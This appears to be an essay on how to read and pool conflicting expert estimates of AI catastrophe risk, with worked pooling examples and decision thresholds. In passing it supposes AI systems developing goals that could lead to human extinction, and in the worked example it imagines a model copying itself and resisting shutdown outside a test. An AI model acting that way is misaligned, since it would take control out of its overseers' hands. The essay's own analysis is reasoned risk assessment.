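According to Rosenberg and colleagues, little of the gap came from misunderstanding or from different expectations about the next few years. The groups disagreed more about the longer term: how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

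These disagreements came from different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Both are true, and the evidence so far doesn't settle which is the better guide to AI. The speed of AI progress since 2023 somewhat weakens the sceptics' starting point, though AI's small effect on the economy so far somewhat supports it.

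The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments. They have a point. If an argument has six steps, and each is 90% likely given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument has only a 53% chance of holding. But its conclusion could still be true even if the argument fails, because a disaster could happen in more than one way.

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann helps explain why talking didn't close the gap. As *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises it, perfectly rational people can't disagree if they begin with the same probabilities and all know one another's current estimates and rationality. When people do disagree, at least one of these conditions isn't met. In this case the groups apparently began from different assumptions, though motives and loyalties could also have played a part.

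Participants also expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because a trusted person's change of mind would suggest that new evidence had appeared. That is reasonable, but it suggests the figures may already reflect some deference. If so, the 11 people in each group provide less evidence than 11 independent opinions would. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, also helped choose the concerned group. The organisers picked both groups because they disagreed, so the figures don't show how common either view is.

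Later work suggests this result is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars in various fields whether an adversarial collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% said it had, 24% said it hadn't and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Many of those scholars could at least run an experiment together, which nobody can do for human extinction. Field's 2025 survey, which found two opposed worldviews among AI experts, fits the same pattern.

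### Two readings of a disagreement that won't go away

Yudkowsky and Soares take the lack of consensus as a sign that the field is immature. On the If Anyone Builds It page, they say that nearly all the Manhattan Project's scientists would have agreed that a global nuclear war could be catastrophic, but the three scientists who shared a Turing Award for deep learning are split two to one on the dangers of superintelligence. They add that immaturity is usually reassuring, because physicists who are still arguing about the basics can't build a bomb. But AI companies can make their systems more powerful without understanding how they work.

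This is a good explanation of why experts disagree, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it doesn't prove their book's thesis. But if nobody understands these systems well, it is also harder to be almost certain that a superhuman one would kill everyone. Their near-certainty makes sense only if ignorance itself makes disaster likely, as it would for someone packing a parachute without instructions. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether building AI is like that.

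Some critics instead conclude that the numbers carry almost no information. A researcher who writes 10% on a survey may just be filling in the box, without a settled belief about extinction. Even careful thought can leave someone with a very wide range. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* gives a 5% to 95% chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years, and a 0.1% to 95% chance that it would then end in catastrophe. Multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together gives a total risk of 0.005% to 90%.

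The critics are probably right about many survey answers, since small changes in wording can alter them so much. They are less convincing about the 2023 collaboration. Participants spent weeks defending their figures against well-informed opponents and still gave similar ones at the end, so the figures reflected beliefs they really held. But a stable belief can still be wrong, and at least one of the two groups was far from the best estimate. We can learn more from the figures about the assumptions people start from than about the size of the risk.

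### Which parts a lay reader can judge

You can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and whether two speakers who give the same date are predicting the same event. You can also work out which kind of expert can judge each premise. In the example about safety tests, that is someone who designs such tests, not a famous AI scientist who has never worked on one. You still need those experts to estimate how likely the premise is, and if they are split between 80% and 40%, you have little basis for choosing a side.

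It also helps to look for what people concede, which takes patience more than expertise. *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* reports that many sceptics, read closely, accept much of what worried researchers say, and that its author became more concerned as a result. A concession is a kind of statement against interest, so it deserves more weight than a repetition of the speaker's main point, unless the speaker grants it only for the sake of argument.

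The 2023 sceptics conceded a good deal in their forecasts for 2100 and the next thousand years, so anyone who cites their 0.12% as proof that AI will never be powerful or dangerous has misunderstood them. Some didn't think their low estimates justified doing less. One said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance, a claim readers can judge without technical knowledge.

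## Turning several opinions into one view

The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration finished with median estimates of 0.12% and 20%. Someone who respects both groups may need one figure, or at least a range, to act on. *Pooling* means combining several people's probabilities into one by a stated rule. For this pair, common pooling rules give results from 0.004% to 10%.

### Two averages and a median

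The *arithmetic mean* of the two estimates is (20% + 0.12%) / 2, or about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the concerned group, so the mean would still be about 10% if the sceptics had said 0.0001%.

The *geometric mean of odds* multiplies the odds and takes a root:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. Their product is 0.0003, and its square root is 0.0173, which is a probability of 1.7%. The arithmetic mean is about six times as high. This rule is also known as averaging log odds, because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer. Very small numbers affect the result strongly. If the sceptics had said 0.0001%, the pooled figure would fall to 0.05%.

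That is useful only if people mean the very small numbers they give. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tried several rules on the 2023 AI Impacts survey and couldn't use this one, because too many of the curves he had fitted to people's answers were indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the pooled figure 0%, so Jensen Huang's 0% for 2030 would outweigh the answers of any number of worried scientists. An analyst can replace the most extreme answers with milder ones, but then the result depends heavily on the chosen cutoff.

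One absurd number can't move the median far, but when opinion splits into two camps, the median depends mostly on which camp has more members. If a sceptic says 0.12% and a worried person says 20%, the median equals the arithmetic mean, about 10%. A third answer of 0.12% would lower the median to 0.12%, while a third answer of 20% would raise it to 20%. Adamczewski chose the median for the survey but had very little confidence that it was an improvement on the mean.

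### What each average assumes

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) worked out when each rule gives exactly the right answer. The arithmetic mean is right when one of several cases applies and you don't know which. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" is 30% likely to be true of the English city and 80% likely to be true of the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either, the claim is 55% likely to be true.

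The geometric mean of odds is right when two people have repeated the same evidence, or when they have separate evidence but each is overconfident by a particular amount, giving odds of 16 to 1 when their own evidence supports only 4 to 1.

A forum post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, argues for the arithmetic mean, partly because averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. Averaging their log odds gives every event 32.5%, a total of 97.5%. The post also points out that one unreliable source can move an average of log odds by any amount.

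A commenter replied with the example of a lottery. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter applied the same ten numbers to whether you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people calculate the odds from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the Covid virus. This time we should trust the tenth person. The numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the numbers can be right in both.

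The 20% and the 0.12% came from groups that had read the same material but started from different assumptions. That resembles the Cambridge case, in which one reading is roughly right and we don't know which, so the arithmetic mean seems easier to defend, though the groups don't need equal weight. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the concerned group has the better assumptions would get 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12%, or about 2%.

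### When the answer should be more extreme than the average

People who have separate evidence can justify more confidence together than any of them has alone. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin. Suppose every possible bias is equally likely, and two experts each see a flip land heads. Each should now give a 2/3 chance of heads on the next flip. Their pooled estimate should stay at 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but rise to 3/4 if they saw different flips, because there have then been two heads.

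*Extremising* is an adjustment for this. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, take a pooled probability *p* and replace it with

*p*ᵃ / (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

where *a* is greater than 1. This is the same as raising the odds to the power *a*. Their first reason is that errors near the ends of the scale are lopsided. Someone whose true estimate is 99% can err upwards by only one point but downwards by many, which pulls the average towards 50%. Their second is that sensible forecasters hold back because they know they are missing information, although the group as a whole may have it. In some of their later research the best value of *a* was below 1, presumably because the forecasts were already too extreme.

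When *a* is 2.5, a value that Baron and colleagues use as an illustration, the 1.7% becomes 0.004%. That is hard to believe as a summary of two groups when one of them said 20%. The formula pushes every estimate away from 50%, which is a strange starting point for a catastrophe that has never happened. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, show that pushing the average away from the *prior*, which is what people would have estimated before seeing any evidence, works better. If the prior is 1%, an average of 10% is above the prior, so extremising should raise it. They also note that the average should not be extremised when all the experts share the same information.

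The prior matters even more if you treat the two figures as entirely separate evidence. Tammet and colleagues give the correct rule for that case: multiply the two odds and divide by the prior odds. Combining 20% and 0.12% this way gives 0.03% with a prior of 50%, 2.9% with a prior of 1%, and 23% with a prior of 0.1%. The last answer is higher than either group's because both groups' evidence raises the risk from 0.1%, the sceptics' slightly and the concerned group's a great deal. Nobody knows the right prior for an AI catastrophe, and the groups had mostly seen the same evidence, so neither multiplying nor extremising suits these two figures.

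### Cooke's method

Another option is to give more weight to people who do well on test questions. The best-known version is Roger Cooke's, which analysts have used for subjects including volcanoes, ice sheets and food poisoning. Experts first answer perhaps ten questions from their own field to which the analyst already knows the answers or soon will know them. For each question, they give a range they think is 90% likely to contain the true answer.

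*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) explains the scoring. *Statistical accuracy* measures how surprising an expert's misses would be if the ranges were as reliable as the expert claimed. For example, an expert whose ranges really were 90% reliable would have a 7% chance of missing the truth on three or more of ten questions, and about a 1 in 110,000 chance of missing it on seven or more. *Informativeness* rewards narrow ranges, since anyone can be accurate by giving a range like "zero to a billion". An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight.

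*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) covers 49 studies, in which only 133 of 516 experts passed a standard test of statistical accuracy. The researchers weighted experts by their performance on some of the test questions, then checked the combined estimates on the rest. This beat weighting everyone equally in 42 of the 49 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, since equal weights were slightly better on accuracy alone. Cooke has an interest in his own method, but he and his colleagues publish the results study by study, including those where equal weights did better.

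The researchers had to check the method on other test questions because the quantities that studies set out to estimate are rarely observed. For volcanoes, it is reasonable to hope that experts who do well on test questions also estimate those quantities well. For AI catastrophe, the most relevant attempt to find such a link didn't find one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, accuracy on the first 38 questions of the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk. Weights based on those questions would reward real skill, but perhaps not skill at judging the risk of AI catastrophe.

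### What resolved questions favour

On questions whose answers are now known, averaging log odds tends to beat averaging probabilities, and moderate extremising has often helped further. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule of this kind on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people, and the rule beat several widely used alternatives. That paper shares four authors with the paper on extremising, so the two are far from independent. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) also preferred averaging log odds when combining five attempts by an AI forecasting system, but called the preference "empirical, not formal".

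This evidence is a weak guide to very small probabilities. Suppose someone gives 300 unrelated events a 0.1% chance each, and none of them happens. Even if the true chance was 1% each, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none. So casting serious doubt on the 1% figure takes about 300 settled questions, more than four times as many as Satopää and colleagues had in total. The rules' scores also come mostly from ordinary questions, on which 0.12% and 1.7% are both close to "no".

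*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls checking estimates against what actually happens a "key unresolved challenge". It adds that expert groups disagree so much that even human estimates are an uncertain standard for judging AI forecasters. Past results are therefore a reason to include the geometric mean of odds, but not to rely on it alone.

### A worked example with five sources

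Suppose you have opinions from the head of an AI company, a researcher who resigned from it, academics who answered a survey, a panel of superforecasters and a sceptical newspaper columnist. All figures and weights in this example are illustrative.

You can start by fixing one question, such as whether AI will, by the end of 2100, cause the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive within a five-year period. You can then write down the probability you would give from the arguments alone, for example 2%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a similar order with groups of experts, who each make an estimate and explain it in writing before they discuss their disagreements and revise.

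You set the weights before you look at anyone's number, starting each source at 1. The company head and the researcher have both worked with unreleased models, but the company head gains from seeming responsible, so you halve that weight. The researcher gave up shares to speak and stays at 1. The academics know AI but may have spent only a minute on the question, and the forecasters have practice but no inside knowledge. You leave both at 1. The columnist has a reputation for scepticism to protect and no special knowledge, so you halve that weight too. You give yourself 0.5 because you are an amateur.

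The next step is to look for sources that depend on one another. The company head and the researcher saw the same models and cite the same incident, and the columnist relies mainly on the superforecasters' report. You guess that the errors within each pair have a correlation of 0.5. Each pair has a combined weight of 1.5, which you divide by 1 + 0.5, as in the formula for the effective number of sources, to get 1.

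Only now do you turn what people said into answers to your question.

| Source | What they said | Your figure | Weight | Weight of the pair or single source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company head | 30% chance that AI goes "badly wrong"; you guess a third of that means deaths on this scale | 10% | 0.5 | 1 (with the researcher) |
| Researcher who resigned | 25% chance of extinction this century | 25% | 1 | 1 (with the company head) |
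| Academic survey | 8% chance of extinction or permanent loss of power; you subtract 3 points for loss of power without mass death | 5% | 1 | 1 |
| Superforecaster panel | 0.5% on exactly your question | 0.5% | 1 | 1 (with the columnist) |
| Columnist | "Science fiction", with no number | 0.1% | 0.5 | 1 (with the panel) |
| You | | 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first step is to pool the estimates within each pair. The company head's odds are 0.111 and the researcher's are 0.333. The researcher has twice the weight, so the pooled odds are (0.111 × 0.333 × 0.333)^(1/3) = 0.231, or a probability of 19%. The same method gives odds of 0.00293, or a probability of 0.29%, for the panel and the columnist.

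Now pool everything. The academics' odds are 0.0526 and yours are 0.0204. Because you have half the weight of the others, you use the square root of your odds, which is 0.143. The weights add up to 3.5, so the pooled odds are

(0.231 × 0.0526 × 0.00293 × 0.143)^(1/3.5) = 0.031

which is a probability of 3.0%.

For the arithmetic mean, the first pair comes to (10% + 25% + 25%) / 3 = 20% and the second to (0.5% + 0.5% + 0.1%) / 3 = 0.37%. The result is (20% + 5% + 0.37% + 0.5 × 2%) / 3.5 = 7.5%.

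Then repeat the calculation with other weights:

| Weights | Geometric mean of odds | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| As set above | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Without the company head and the researcher | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| Without the superforecasters and the columnist | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| All five sources at 1, with no grouping | 2.4% | 7.6% |

The answers run from 1.4% to 10.4%, so you record "roughly 1% to 10%". In this example, the choice of rule and whether you listen to company insiders at all matter more than allowing for interests and dependence. That allowance made little difference, as the last row shows, because it reduced the weight of both sides about equally. It would have mattered much more if four of the five sources had been colleagues who all feared AI.

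The probability you guess for the columnist matters a little too. If you read "science fiction" as 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.0% to 2.4%, while the arithmetic mean stays at 7.5%.

The last step is to write down what would change the range. For example, you might plan to consult the superforecasters again if an independent evaluator confirms that a model has copied itself and resisted shutdown outside a test. You might give the researcher's view less weight if a disaster they expected by 2030 hasn't happened by then. Deciding this in advance makes it harder to explain away unwelcome news.

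### False precision

The 3.0% figure can look like a measurement even though it is based on guesses, which is a good reason to record a range and drop the decimal places. The range shows only how much the answer moved when you changed a few choices. It doesn't have a 90% chance of containing the truth, and the best estimate could lie outside it.

Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, as well as asking for a probability. Each answer can be written as a share of 1, with the remainder counting as ignorance. Lohn calculates probability as the evidence for divided by the total evidence for and against. An expert who says 25% might therefore mean 0.25 for, 0.75 against and no ignorance, while another might mean 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 ignorance, because 0.001 / 0.004 is also 25%.

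The difference affects how long the estimate is likely to last. If new information adds another 0.001 to the second expert's evidence for catastrophe, the probability rises from 25% to 40%. The first expert has no remaining ignorance for new evidence to reduce.

Combining these fuller answers again raises the problem of choosing a rule. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If both assign the rest to ignorance, their combined certainty is 32%, because each adds a reason for worry and neither gives a reason against it. If both assign the rest to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the combined figure is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and accepts that his measures, too, try to "quantify the unknowable". His two questions are still worth asking, since a reader can learn from the answers without combining them.

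A judgment expressed without numbers still involves guesswork. Someone who says the risk is "real but small" has also weighed the sources, but nobody can see how, and two people can agree on the phrase while one means 0.1% and the other 10%.

### Choosing weights to get the answer you want

In the example, someone who wants to play down the risk can report 1.4% by leaving out the company insiders and using the geometric mean of odds. Someone who wants to raise the alarm can report 10.4% by leaving out the superforecasters and the columnist and using the arithmetic mean. Both can give respectable reasons, since insiders do have interests and superforecasters did underestimate AI progress.

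The best protection is to set the weights and the rule before looking at the numbers, but this is difficult when the sources are famous and you already know roughly what they think. You can check yourself by imagining that each source had said the opposite. If you would trust the researcher less had they resigned and then announced that AI is safe, your weight depends on their conclusion and needs to change. It also helps to show every version of the calculation, as in the table, because a reader who sees only one result can't tell whether you picked it from several.

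### Acting on a range of 1% to 10%

You don't always need to know where in the range the truth lies. Tammet and colleagues describe a standard rule, which is to take a precaution if the probability of the loss is greater than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If the precaution works only some of the time, you multiply the loss by the share of cases in which it works.

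Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, and each of three possible safety measures had a one-in-ten chance of preventing it. If the catastrophe were otherwise certain, each measure would save $10 trillion on average.

| Cost of the measure | Worth taking if the risk is above | Decision for a range of 1% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.5% | Take it |
| $500 billion | 5% | The range doesn't settle it |
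| $2 trillion | 20% | Don't take it |

People who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 10% should agree about the first and third measures. They disagree about the second, and the answer could depend on the pooling rule, since the arithmetic mean in the worked example was 7.5% and the geometric mean of odds was 3.0%. This would not happen if the threshold were 50%, because Tammet and colleagues prove that for two forecasts, both rules always give results on the same side of 50%. But precautions against catastrophe usually have much lower thresholds.

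If you have to decide about the second measure now, the arithmetic mean is the better guide. Expected losses rise in proportion to probability, so a fair chance that the worried sources are right should count in full, however low the sceptics' estimate is. If you can wait, you could fund research that might narrow the range, or try a cheaper, reversible version of the measure.

The range of risk estimates, from 1% to 10%, is much less useful when nobody knows whether a measure would help. A pause in one country might reduce the risk, or it might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead. The decision then depends on whether the pause would raise or lower the risk, and by how much, which you can't work out from either estimate.

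It also can't guide people who treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because for them nearly any effective precaution is worthwhile whether the risk is 1%, 10% or even 0.0001%. And people who agree on the range and the costs may still disagree about who should pay for a precaution, or whether a company may impose a 1% risk on people who never consented to it.
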